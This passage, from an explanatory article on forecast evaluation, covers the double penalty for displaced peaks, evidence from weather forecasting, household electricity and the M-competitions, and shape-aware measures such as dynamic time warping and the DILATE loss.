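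The limit also depends on the shape of the peak. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, considered a sharp-edged area of rain that covers half of the map. The displaced forecast has a lower RMSE than the best flat forecast only if more than three quarters of its rain area overlaps with the real one, so the shift must be less than one eighth of a cycle. For absolute error, the same calculation gives a limit of one quarter of a cycle.

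MAE and MSE can therefore disagree about a block-shaped peak. If the outcomes are 10, 30, 30, 30, 10 and 10, a forecast with the same block one week late has a lower MAE than a flat line at 20 (6.7 versus 10) but a higher MSE (133 versus 100). Goeber and Wilson also added a narrow pulse to a broad wave, like a weather front within a larger system. Leaving out the pulse gave a lower RMSE once the displacement exceeded about a fifth of the pulse's wavelength, so sharp details need much more precise timing than broad ones.

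### When the timing is uncertain

The timing of a cycle is usually uncertain when the forecast is made. Suppose the yearly cycle is equally likely to come two months early, on time or two months late. The best forecast under squared error is the average of the three curves. It peaks at the expected time, but its swings are only two thirds of the true size.

If early and late shifts are equally likely, the best size under squared error is

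```
a × average of cos(2πs/P) over the possible shifts
```

In the example, the cosine is 1 for no shift and 0.5 for a shift of two months in either direction, so the average is 2/3. The flattened cycle has 56% of the flat line's expected squared error, and the full-size cycle has 67%. With more uncertainty about the timing, the best cycle becomes flatter, and if the peak is equally likely to come at any time of year, the best forecast is a flat line.

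Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast for each month is the median of the possible values. In the month when the peak is most likely, the three possible curves are at 100%, 50% and 50% of their full height, so the median is 50%. One month earlier or later, the median is 87%. The forecast with the lowest expected MASE therefore has two peaks a year, although the forecaster knows there will be only one.

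For the sharp peak of 30 units, forecasting the full peak beats a flat line at 10, on average, only if the forecaster is more than 50% sure of the week. This holds for MAE, MSE and sMAPE. If the chance of a peak is 40% in week 3 and 30% in each of the weeks beside it, the best forecast under MASE is flat at 10. Under squared error, the best forecast is 10, 16, 18, 16, 10, 10, which is a low hump wider than any real peak.

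### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Meteorologists ran into this problem when their models became more detailed. A model with a fine grid can produce narrow bands of rain and strong local winds, but often puts them in slightly the wrong place. Bougeault (2003), in *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements*, reported that high-resolution models commonly scored worse than coarser ones, and cited discussions of the problem going back to 1983. Forecasters still found the detailed models very useful. A model might misplace an isolated thunderstorm but give good information about its timing and severity.

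In *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, Lledó, Haiden and colleagues (2023) describe the same conflict in new forecasts on a 4.5 km grid. As in the six-week example, a forecast with a displaced feature has twice the absolute error of a flat forecast, although a person would usually judge the flat one worse, especially if the displacement is small. They warn that developers who rely on RMSE may be tempted to tune a model towards too little variability.

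In models that learn from data, training on squared error has already produced the flattening that the theory predicts. Squared error favours forecasts whose variability shrinks in line with their correlation with the outcomes. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, tracked a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, as it trained on this measure. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the strength of the forecast patterns first fell and then partly recovered, staying close to their correlation with the real ones throughout. A later GraphCast forecast of the 2022 storm Eunice, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth.

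Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the forecast. ECMWF's 2015 guide calls reduced variability bad in a model of the atmosphere but good in a processed forecast for end users, because it lowers the error. Its current guide recommends the ensemble mean, the average of many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. According to ECMWF, this average smooths out many small features, but by one standard measure of pressure patterns, it was as good nine days ahead as a single ensemble member was at seven. That measure is a correlation, so shrinking every departure from normal by the same factor would not improve it. The gain came from averaging away details whose positions the individual forecasts could not predict reliably.

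Goeber and Wilson give an example in which users of the same forecasts would disagree about which is better. Heavy rain falls in one grid square. One model puts the right amount in the next square, and another spreads it thinly over four squares, including the correct one. A customer who would lose a lot by missing light rain is better off with the smooth forecast. A customer for whom false alarms are expensive is better off with the displaced forecast for light rain, but with the smooth forecast for heavy rain, because the smooth forecast never predicts heavy rain.

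### How often does this happen? Evidence from household electricity

The invented series prove that a flat line can beat a nearly correct peak, and they show exactly when this happens. They can't show how often real forecasts meet those conditions, because the person who invents the series also chooses the size of the error. Real forecasts also rarely contain only one kind of error. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* points out that location errors in rainfall forecasts are always mixed with errors in intensity and, more generally, with systematic bias.

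Household electricity demand offers some evidence of how often such cases occur in practice. A home's use jumps when somebody showers, cooks or charges a car, and the timing of these peaks changes from day to day. National demand is much smoother because the irregularities of millions of homes largely cancel out.

Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, wanted forecasts for deciding when to charge and discharge a battery. They began with an invented series of 20 periods and one peak. They measured error by the 4-norm, which raises each error to the fourth power, adds them up and takes the fourth root, so that large misses dominate. A good forecast of the peak had an error of 0.20, and a flat forecast at the average had 0.82. A forecast with the peak slightly displaced had 0.99, almost the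 same as one with the peak far away, at 1.00. Like the peak of 25 in the right week, the good forecast shows that a point measure can give a well-timed shape a lower error than a flat line.

They then used smart-meter data from 600 British homes. Each home had ten weeks of half-hourly readings, and the researchers forecast the tenth week one day at a time, starting each midnight. They compared three methods:

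- The flat forecast was the home's average use over the previous seven days, repeated for every half-hour.
- The "last week" forecast repeated the readings from the same day of the previous week.
- The averaged forecast combined the readings from the same weekday in earlier weeks, after moving some of them slightly in time so that their peaks lined up.

| Method | Homes where it beat the flat forecast | Homes where the flat forecast did at least as well |
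|---|---|---|
| Last week's readings | 105 | 495 |
| Averaged forecast | 360 | 240 |

The flat forecast did at least as well as last week's readings in 83% of homes, and at least as well as the averaged forecast in 40%. These counts are based on the 4-norm, which Haben and colleagues chose because it penalizes missed peaks heavily. The 4-norm also softens the double penalty, since two equal misses give only 1.19 times the error of one, compared with twice the error under MAE. The counts don't show in how many homes the flat forecast would have been the better one under MASE.

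In *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, a later account for general readers, Stephen Haben says that a flat forecast beat a more realistic one in 35% of homes. This figure matches the 208 homes in which the averaged forecast lost to the flat one on the ordinary 4-norm but beat it once the researchers allowed its readings to move by up to an hour and a half. It leaves out another 32 homes in which the flat forecast did at least as well with or without those shifts.

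The double penalty may not have caused every win for the flat forecast. Last week's readings include one-off variations, and repeating them reduces accuracy just as adding random noise does. In a home with no stable routine, a flat forecast should beat last week's readings even if no forecast peak falls just before or after a real one.

Haben and colleagues examined three homes more closely. Household A had one or two large peaks at regular times of day, and both of the detailed forecasts beat the flat one. The flat forecast did best in household B, which had small irregular peaks on top of steady use, and in household C, which had large irregular peaks. They also measured how far the forecast readings had to move to fit the outcomes best. For B and C, the distances were close to what random matching would give, as long as the permitted moves were under five hours. In neither home do the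 forecasts look like good peak forecasts that were only slightly late, although in B the forecast had already captured the regular part of demand.

Haben's article uses a different case, an occupant who gets up at seven on four weekdays and oversleeps by an hour on the fifth. On the late day, a forecast of the usual routine incurs the double penalty, and a flat line would score better. Over all five days, though, the routine forecast does much better. If a missed peak and a false peak each add one unit of error, the routine forecast has an error of two units on the late day and none on the others, while a flat line at the background level has an error of one unit every day, or five in total. The flat line would have the lower absolute error only if the occupant were late on more than half of the days.

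Haben and colleagues considered the flat forecast useless for scheduling a battery because it doesn't show when to charge. That inference is reasonable, but they left tests with an actual battery schedule to later work. They also thought ordinary point measures were adequate for the smoother demand on high-voltage networks.

Seven years later, *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found very little progress towards reliable ways to score detailed household forecasts. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) ranks its models by MAE but also reports the error measure that Haben and colleagues designed to allow for small shifts in timing. It leaves out sMAPE because many readings are at or near zero.

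The double penalty also depends on the time resolution of the data. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses MASE as its main point measure, but it forecasts each home's daily total. Cooking dinner an hour late doesn't change that total, so the double penalty doesn't arise. But charging a battery in time for dinner requires a forecast of the hour when demand will rise.

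## Forecasting competitions: how flat forecasts rank and whether the measure changes the order

Household electricity use has sharp peaks at irregular times, which makes it an unusually hard test for a forecast with a realistic shape. The series in the M-competitions come mainly from business, economics and demography, and most are smoother and change more slowly. The organisers published the scores of simple benchmarks alongside those of the entrants, so readers can check where a flat line did well or badly.

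### How M3 and M4 worked

According to *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), M3 had 3,003 series, including 645 yearly and 756 quarterly ones, while M4, held in 2018, had 100,000. Of the M4 series, 48,000 were monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly, and only 414 were hourly. M4 entrants received the history of each series without its name or dates and submitted one path of forecasts, which covered 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours, depending on the series.

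The M3 organisers reported five measures, including sMAPE and the average rank. M4 instead ranked its entries by a single number, the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method with a benchmark called Naive2:

```
OWA = ½ × ( mean sMAPE / mean sMAPE of Naive2
          + mean MASE  / mean MASE of Naive2 )
```

The division comes after averaging over all the series. An OWA below 1 means that a method did better than Naive2 on the average of the two ratios.

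Naive2 is a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. A program first tests whether the series has a seasonal pattern. If so, it divides each observation by the typical ratio of that season to the surrounding average, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies the seasonal ratios back in. The forecast is therefore flat only when the program detects no seasonal pattern. M4 applied the same adjustment to its version of simple exponential smoothing, so that benchmark isn't always flat either.

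Simple exponential smoothing had an sMAPE of 13.09% and a MASE of 1.885, compared with 13.56% and 1.912 for Naive2. The ratios to Naive2 are 0.965 and 0.986, and their average, the OWA, is about 0.975. The organisers' main benchmark was Comb, the average of simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and a damped-trend method, whose trend fades over the horizon. Its published sMAPE was 12.55%. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which re-ran the M4 benchmarks in new software, reported 12.67% for Comb and matched the naive forecasts exactly.

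Smyl's winning method, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an sMAPE of 11.4%. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

### Where a seasonal shape paid off

The table gives the OWA for each frequency. For damped trend and Comb, it shows the published scores, calculated from the re-run scores and the differences that *Forecasting with sktime* reports.

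| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.59 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Naive2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, adjusted | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Damped trend | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
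| Comb | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| Smyl's method | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.44 |

The three naive forecasts are identical for yearly, weekly and daily data because M4 set the seasonal period to 1 at those frequencies. They differ greatly on hourly data, where many series have a strong daily cycle and a flat forecast misses both cycles in the 48-hour horizon.

| Forecast | Monthly sMAPE | Monthly MASE | Hourly sMAPE | Hourly MASE |
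|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15.3% | 1.21 | 43.0% | 11.61 |
| Seasonal naive | 16.0% | 1.26 | 13.9% | 1.19 |
| Naive2 | 14.4% | 1.06 | 18.4% | 2.40 |

On hourly data, the flat naive forecast has three times the sMAPE of the seasonal naive forecast and nearly ten times its MASE. This is strong evidence that both scores reward a seasonal shape when the pattern is predictable.

On monthly data, however, the seasonal naive forecast is less accurate than the flat naive forecast. It copies last year's level as well as its pattern, so it misses any growth since then. Naive2 also uses the seasonal pattern but takes its level from the latest observation, and it is more accurate than both. Comparing the flat naive forecast with Naive2 therefore better isolates the value of the seasonal pattern. Adding the pattern cuts sMAPE by 5% on monthly data and by 57% on hourly data.

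Exponential smoothing gives a similar result. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a collection of datasets with benchmark scores, applied simple exponential smoothing to the M4 data. The method's sMAPE on yearly data was 16.4%, the same as in the competition, because yearly data have no season to adjust for. On hourly data its sMAPE was 43.0%, compared with 18.1% for the seasonally adjusted version in M4 and 11.7% for a single regression fitted to all the hourly series together. Seasonal adjustment made much less difference on monthly data, where the sMAPE was 14.4% without it and 13.6% with it.

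Hourly data also have a weekly cycle, which the M4 benchmarks ignored. Castle and colleagues entered a method called Card, which modelled both the daily and weekly cycles and had an hourly sMAPE of 8.9%. A simpler method of theirs, which adjusted only for the daily cycle, had an sMAPE of 18.4%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but modelling the weekly cycle probably explains much of the gap.

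Forecasts that moved in the wrong way scored poorly. In the re-run, Holt's method, which extends the latest trend in a straight line, had an hourly OWA of 2.64. Comb also scored poorly, at 1.56, partly because it includes Holt's method.

On daily data, by contrast, Smyl's method, the best overall, had an OWA of 1.05, slightly worse than repeating the last value. Castle and colleagues found it very hard to beat a random walk on these series, as they expected for largely financial data. In theory, the best forecast for such series is a flat line at the last observation.

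The overall M4 results mainly reflect slow series, in which seasonal patterns matter less, and hardly reflect the hourly ones. Over all 100,000 series, the flat naive forecast had an sMAPE of 14.2% and the seasonal naive forecast had 14.7%. Using the seasonal naive method for the hourly series and the flat one for everything else would have improved the flat forecast's overall score by only 0.12 points, because just one series in 240 was hourly.

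Even so, a completely flat method, unadjusted exponential smoothing, didn't do especially well. If we combine the Monash scores with M4's weekly and daily ones, it scores about 13.7%, compared with 13.1% for the adjusted version and 11.4% for the winner.

### Why half a trend beats a full one

The yearly series have no seasonal pattern, so the methods' forecasts differ mainly in how steeply they rise or fall. The table gives the published M4 scores for the first four methods and Castle and colleagues' own result for the last.

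| Forecast | Slope | Yearly sMAPE | Yearly MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | none | 16.3% | 3.97 |
| Holt's method | the latest estimated trend | 16.4% | 3.55 |
| Damped trend | the latest trend, fading with each step | 15.2% | 3.38 |
| Theta | half of the long-run trend | 14.6% | 3.38 |
| THIMA.log | half of the average growth rate | 13.6% | 3.05 |

A damped trend shrinks at every step. If the forecast rises by 1 unit in the first year and each later rise is 90% of the one before, it gains 4.7 units over six years, compared with 6 for an undamped trend, and can never gain more than 10.

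The Theta method fits a straight line to the whole history, and then adds half of its slope to a forecast from simple exponential smoothing. Castle and colleagues wanted to know why this worked, so they built a simpler method with the same main ingredient. They called it THIMA, for trend-halved integrated moving average. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the average change from one period to the next, τ, and subtract half of it from every change.
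2. Fit a model with one parameter to what is left. The parameter measures how much of the latest surprise is likely to be reversed or continued.
3. Start from the last observation, correct it for the latest surprise, and add half of the average change for each period ahead.

```
forecast(T + h) = y(T) + h × τ/2 + correction
```

The correction is the same at every horizon, so the forecast is a straight line with half the historical slope. THIMA.log applies the same method to the logarithms of nearly all the series, which halves the growth rate and produces a smooth curve.

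A short calculation shows why shrinking the trend helps. Suppose the true average change is μ, the changes have variance σ², and the forecaster has seen n of them. The estimated trend then has an error variance of σ²/n. If the forecaster multiplies the estimate by c, the trend adds this much to the expected squared error h periods ahead:

```
h² × [ (1 − c)² × μ² + c² × σ²/n ]

best c = μ² / (μ² + σ²/n)
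```

For growth typical of the yearly M4 data, with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the best multiplier is 0.47 after 15 observations and 0.64 after 29, the median length of the yearly series. These values from a simple model are close to one half, a choice that Castle and colleagues call arbitrary. They also found sudden breaks in growth in the M4 data, which make past trends less reliable and are another reason to shrink them.

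Errors in the slope accumulate, so the choice matters more at longer horizons. On the yearly data available to entrants, THIMA.log's sMAPE was 4% lower than the naive forecast's at one year ahead and 25% lower over six years.

None of the five forecasts in the table has a turning point. Their scores differ because some had slopes closer to what happened. The best of them, THIMA.log, has a yearly OWA of about 0.80, only slightly worse than the 0.78 of Smyl's far more complicated method. On these series, a forecaster could get most of the available improvement from a smooth curve.

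Smyl's method gained its advantage by learning from many series at once. On Castle and colleagues' simulated yearly series, its sMAPE was 13.1%, but this rose to 17.8%, the same as the naive forecast's, when they trained it on each series separately. The method may also have had an unfair advantage in M4, where the series covered different, undisclosed dates, because it could have learned from one series what happened later in another. It still won on the simulated series, which were independent and so ruled out this advantage.

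### Few M5 and VN1 entrants beat the simple benchmarks

In the M5 competition, held in 2020, teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. They also had data on promotions and special days. Pollet (2023), in *Are advanced sales forecasting methods really better than simple ones?*, summarises the organisers' results. Of the 5,507 teams, 48% beat the naive forecast, 35% beat the seasonal naive forecast, and 7.5% beat exponential smoothing.

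The seasonal naive forecast must have scored better than the flat one, since fewer teams beat it. Forecasting weekly shopping patterns therefore seems to have improved scores somewhat, as forecasting the daily cycle did in M4. Exponential smoothing includes seasonal methods, so the 7.5% figure is evidence for simple methods in general, not flat ones specifically. The figure also reflects the skill of the entrants as much as the accuracy of the methods, because an open contest attracts beginners.

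The winner's error was 22.4% below that of exponential smoothing, and each of the top 50 teams improved on it by at least 14%. The best method was 31% better than the benchmark for a store's total sales, but only 3% better for one product in one store. Adding up thousands of products averages out much of their individual noise and leaves the shared weekly and holiday patterns. A single product may sell only a few units a week, and a nearly flat forecast is hard to beat when so little of the variation is predictable.

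In VN1, held in September and October 2024, more than 250 participants or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The score was the total absolute error plus the size of the total bias, both as percentages of total sales. Like sMAPE and MASE, it does not depend on the order of the weeks.

Nicolas Vandeput, who organised VN1, wrote in Foresight (2025) that the main surprise was how few competitors beat the naive forecast. One participant tried several models, submitted the naive forecast, and came twelfth with a score of 50.7%, compared with 46.4% for the winners. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%.

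The naive forecast and the moving average are both flat lines, so the 30-point gap between them came entirely from their levels. The test began on 8 January, so the moving average included the busy weeks before the end of the year and was much too high. The naive forecast used only the latest week. Vandeput considered this a quirk of the timing and thought the naive forecast would probably have done worse a few weeks later. VN1 is better evidence that a flat forecast needs the right level than that flat forecasts usually do well.

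An earlier tourism competition, the first to use MASE, had a similar result on lower-frequency data. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* notes that few methods beat the naive forecast on the competition's yearly series.

### Does the choice of measure change the order?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether the choice of error measure changes how forecasts rank. In 1992, Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy compared error measures on yearly and quarterly economic series and judged RMSE too unreliable for comparing methods across series. Robert Fildes studied the problem the same year. Egrioglu and Fildes say earlier research on the competitions found that rankings depended on the measure.

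In M4, sMAPE and MASE mostly agreed. Egrioglu and Fildes cite the organisers' figure of about 0.90 for the correlation between them. The scores in *Forecasting with sktime* give a similar correlation, 0.91, between the sMAPE and MASE rankings of the 12 benchmarks and entries it re-ran.

Despite this high correlation, the two measures can still disagree substantially. On yearly data, Holt's method and the naive forecast had almost the same sMAPE, but Holt's method had an 11% lower MASE. On hourly data, the two measures ranked a small neural network and the seasonal naive forecast in opposite orders. The network had a slightly lower sMAPE (13.2% against 13.9%), but its MASE of 2.35 was about twice as high.

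*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), a large empirical study that compared methods by their average ranks, provides the broadest evidence that the choice of measure matters little. It found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between those of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. This is consistent with Gneiting's demonstration that a mismatched measure can favour a useless forecast. Gneiting's optimist and pessimist gave absurd forecasts on purpose, while most methods in a large comparison try to forecast roughly the middle of the distribution.

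How an analyst averages the scores can matter as much as the formula. Egrioglu and Fildes re-ranked the ten best M4 entries by their median scores, because a few series with very large errors pull up the mean. Smyl's method had a median sMAPE of 6.3%, compared with a mean of 11.4%, and it fell from first to second on the median version of OWA.

Egrioglu and Fildes conclude that the M4 rankings are not robust, but the gaps are tiny. The new leader had a median-based OWA of 0.8037, and Smyl's method had 0.8048. The same six entries filled the top six places with both means and medians. The results therefore distinguish strong entries from weaker ones fairly well but can't reliably order the strongest.

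Changing which series are scored has effects of a similar size. When *Foundation or Formula?* scored M4 entries on a sample of 1,000 monthly series, their OWAs differed from the published ones by up to 0.03, as much as the entries differed from each other. Comb beat Theta in that sample, at 0.911 against 0.926, but Theta was slightly ahead on all 48,000 monthly series.

### Why agreement says nothing about shape

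sMAPE and MASE both ignore the order of the periods, so agreement between them can't reveal whether a method forecasts realistic paths. It can only make a result about the size of the errors more convincing.

Egrioglu and Fildes also tried a measure that does depend on the order of the periods. This measure, direction accuracy, is the share of periods in which the forecast and the outcome are both above, or both below, the previous period's outcome. Smyl's method came first again, with 55.8%. Card rose from ninth by OWA to second, with 55.2%, and a version of Theta fell from eighth to last, with 51.4%. The order changed much more than it did between sMAPE and MASE.

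But this isn't a clean test of shape either, because it compares each forecast with the previous outcome instead of the previous forecast. If the series is independent, symmetric noise, a flat forecast at its centre gets the direction right 75% of the time, even though it never moves. When the last outcome was high, for example, the flat forecast is below that outcome, and the next outcome usually is too.

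A competition ranking is also a poor guide to which method is most accurate on a single series. Smyl's method had the lowest sMAPE of the ten best entries on 18.5% of the series. The next highest share, 14.2%, belonged to the method that finished tenth overall.

### Objections to M4 and advice on choosing a measure

Practitioners objected more to the choice of series than to the scores. In *The M4 forecasting competition*, Fry and Brundage (2019) questioned the emphasis on monthly and less frequent data. At Google, where both worked, forecasters more often dealt with daily, hourly and five-minute series. These can have several seasonal patterns at once, which may change over time.

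They also wanted future competitions to include related series, such as the sales of one product in many shops, along with outside information and messier data. Google plans its data centre capacity for the 95th percentile of demand or higher. Fry and Brundage said that for some of these problems, accurate upper percentiles often matter more than an accurate point forecast. Capacity planners need to know about peaks, but M4's point scores don't measure accuracy at peaks separately.

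More frequent data would not always favour forecasts with more shape. Fry and Brundage compared M4 with 145,000 daily series of Wikipedia traffic from a 2017 competition. The Wikipedia series were more random and less seasonal, so a smooth or flat forecast might do relatively well on many of them. Even so, machine-learning methods did better in that competition than in M4.

In *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) objected that the M-competitions had left out intermittent series for 40 years, although they say that spare parts, which typically have intermittent demand, make up 60% of any inventory. M5 later included many such series. The paper also criticises researchers who present a new method as an advance after beating only a naive forecast or a moving average, and recommends comparing it with Theta, damped trend, automatic statistical models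 and simple combinations. This standard is sensible for slow data, but the hourly results show that a good seasonal benchmark is also needed. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), who include the M-competitions' organiser, later set out a systematic approach to designing competitions.

Hewamalage and colleagues advise analysts to choose a measure that suits their data. They criticise researchers who treat MAPE as a generic error measure and use it even for values between −1 and 1. Following this advice helps prevent infinite scores and useless zero forecasts, but sMAPE and MASE are still insensitive to the timing of a peak.

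Recent benchmarks use MASE more often than sMAPE. GIFT-Eval, a large benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, uses MASE and a score for predictive distributions, and fev-bench also reports MASE. sMAPE is still used mainly where researchers reuse the M4 data. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), a comparison of the components of neural forecasting models, reports sMAPE, MASE and OWA for its short-term forecasts, so M4's scoring rules still affect which new models look best.

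## Experiments with measures that reward shape

The order of the periods has no effect on sMAPE or MASE, so researchers who want to score shape have had to invent other measures. Many of these researchers work on neural networks that forecast hundreds of periods ahead, a field that ranks its models mostly by MSE and MAE.

### The case against long-horizon benchmarks

In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue that this ranking has become the field's goal. Most papers test new models on the same few datasets, at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 periods, and call the model with the lowest average error the best. The margins can be tiny. In one of their examples, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has improved when a model lowers its MSE by 0.003, and say that users often care more about trends, seasonal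 patterns and sudden changes of behaviour.

They want researchers to report how close the forecasts are to the outcomes, whether the forecasts keep the structure of the series, and whether they help with a decision. To check structure, they suggest applying standard diagnostics to the forecasts, such as measures of trend and seasonal strength. They did not test whether these diagnostics pick better forecasts.

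One common measure of seasonal strength is 1 minus the share of the detrended variance left after removing the seasonal pattern. If a series consists of a seasonal pattern and noise with equal variances, its seasonal strength is about 0.5. The conditional mean repeats the pattern without the noise, so its seasonal strength is 1. Choosing the forecast whose seasonal strength is closest to that of the series would therefore favor a sample path, which has twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean. A good forecast should often look more regular than the series, but comparing seasonal strengths is still useful for catching a forecast that has no seasonal pattern at all.

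Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto would probably agree, since they do not want forecasts to copy noise. They say that a model that smooths over isolated outliers may describe a series better but have a higher MSE or MAE. This is true if the competing model predicts the outliers. If nobody could have predicted them, though, the smooth forecast can already be expected to score better on the usual error measures.

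Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, criticise the same benchmarks but mainly blame the data, because most of the standard datasets have strong, stable cycles that simple linear models forecast well. They want more varied datasets and a simple baseline in every comparison. A new measure of shape would not fix this problem, because a simple model that repeats a stable cycle would also score well on shape.

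### Dynamic time warping

The best-known measure of shape is dynamic time warping (DTW), which came from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. DTW stretches two series in time until they match as closely as possible, and then adds up the differences that remain. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between every outcome and every forecast, including those for different periods.
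2. Match the first outcome with the first forecast, and the last with the last.
3. Between these ends, move forward through the outcomes, the forecasts or both, one period at a time and never backwards. One value can match several values in the other series.
4. Choose the route with the smallest total difference. This total is the DTW distance.

A computer can find the smallest total without trying every route by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the smallest total for reaching that pair of periods, which is the pair's own difference plus the smallest total among the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left.

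The grid below compares outcomes of 10, 10, 30, 10, 10 and 10 with a forecast whose peak comes one week late.

| Outcome | F1 = 10 | F2 = 10 | F3 = 10 | F4 = 30 | F5 = 10 | F6 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Week 2: 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Week 3: 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Week 4: 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 5: 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
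| Week 6: 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The distance, in the bottom right cell, is 0. The second week's outcome is paired with two forecasts, which delays the rest of the outcomes by a week so that the two peaks line up. A forecast with its peak two weeks late also has a distance of 0. A flat forecast at 10 has a distance of 20, because the outcome of 30 has to be paired with a 10.

This reverses the double penalty, but DTW also fails to penalize some errors that matter. If the forecast has a peak in weeks 3 and 4, DTW can match both of its 30s to the single real 30, so the distance is 0 even though the forecast totals 100 units and the shop sold 80. Haben and colleagues rejected DTW for household electricity partly for this reason. They also objected that DTW keeps events in their original order, while people do not always cook and wash in the same order.

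DTW also gives a nearly perfect score to a rolling naive forecast, which copies the series one period late.

An analyst can limit the stretching by forbidding matches between periods that are too far apart. With a limit of one week, the forecast with its peak one week late still has a distance of 0, but the one with its peak two weeks late has a distance of 40, twice the flat line's. Another version penalizes matches more heavily the further apart the periods are.

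*BrainDyn* (2026), a study of brain activity, reports DTW alongside MSE and MAE because a slightly shifted forecast can reproduce a signal's shape and still have a large error. It divides the DTW distance by the number of matches along the route so that series of different lengths are comparable. That number is not always unique, because several routes can tie for the smallest distance. For the flat forecast at 10, the tied routes have between 6 and 11 matches, so the normalised distance could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.3, depending on which route the software uses.

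### Allowing limited shifts

Haben and colleagues designed a measure for household demand. It reorders the forecast values to make the error as small as possible, without moving any value by more than a set number of periods. Unlike in DTW, each forecast value counts exactly once, so a forecaster can't use one peak twice or hide an extra one.

The table compares the measures on the six-week example. All of them use absolute differences, added up over the six weeks.

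| Forecast | No shifts | DTW | Shifts of up to 1 week | Shifts of up to 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Peak one week late | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak two weeks late | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Peak in weeks 3 and 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Peak three weeks late, in week 6 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In a 20-period series that Haben and colleagues invented, the flat forecast had an error of 0.82. The forecast with a slightly displaced peak had an error of 0.99 with no shifts allowed, which fell to 0.79, 0.48 and 0.20 when values could shift by up to one, two and three periods. The well-timed forecast also had an error of 0.20, so to distinguish the two, Haben and colleagues report how far the values had to move on average.

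On the 600 homes, they allowed shifts of up to an hour and a half. This reduced the number of homes where last week's readings failed to beat the flat forecast from 495 to 225. For the averaged forecast, the number fell from 240 to 32. This was not an independent test of the averaged forecast, because its method lines up earlier weeks with the same matching procedure that the measure uses.

The measure also favours forecasts that vary, because rearranging the values never raises a forecast's error and can lower it unless the forecast is flat. On independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, a random sample path has an average absolute error of 1.13σ, against 0.80σ for a flat line at the mean, the best point forecast. If values can be rearranged freely within blocks of four periods, the random path's error falls to 0.73σ, below that of the flat line, even though the path contains no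 information about when the series will rise or fall.

The limit on shifts therefore needs a practical reason. Haben and colleagues call the choice largely subjective and suggest basing it on how much a battery could reduce peak demand. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* addresses the same choice for household energy management. Haben and colleagues also suggest penalising peaks forecast too late more heavily than those forecast too early, since a battery has to be charged before the peak.

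### Training a network on shape and timing

A neural network learns by making many small changes that reduce a training loss, a measure of its errors. DTW is awkward as a training loss because the route with the smallest total mismatch can switch abruptly when a forecast changes slightly. Soft-DTW, a smoothed version, instead uses a weighted combination of all routes, giving more weight to those with less mismatch.

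Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, added a separate penalty for bad timing. Their loss, DILATE, is

```
DILATE = α × shape + (1 − α) × timing
```

The shape term is soft-DTW. The timing term is calculated from the DTW alignment with the smallest total distance. It is the sum, over all matched pairs of values, of the squared number of periods between them, divided by the squared length of the horizon. DILATE uses a smoothed version of this sum too. In the six-week example, the timing error is at least 0.08 for a peak one week late and 0.39 for one two weeks late, while the DTW distance is 0 for both.

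The timing term is not meaningful on its own, because a flat forecast has no peak that could be misplaced and so can have a timing error of 0. When Le Guen and Thome gave the shape term almost no weight, both the squared error and the shape error became very large.

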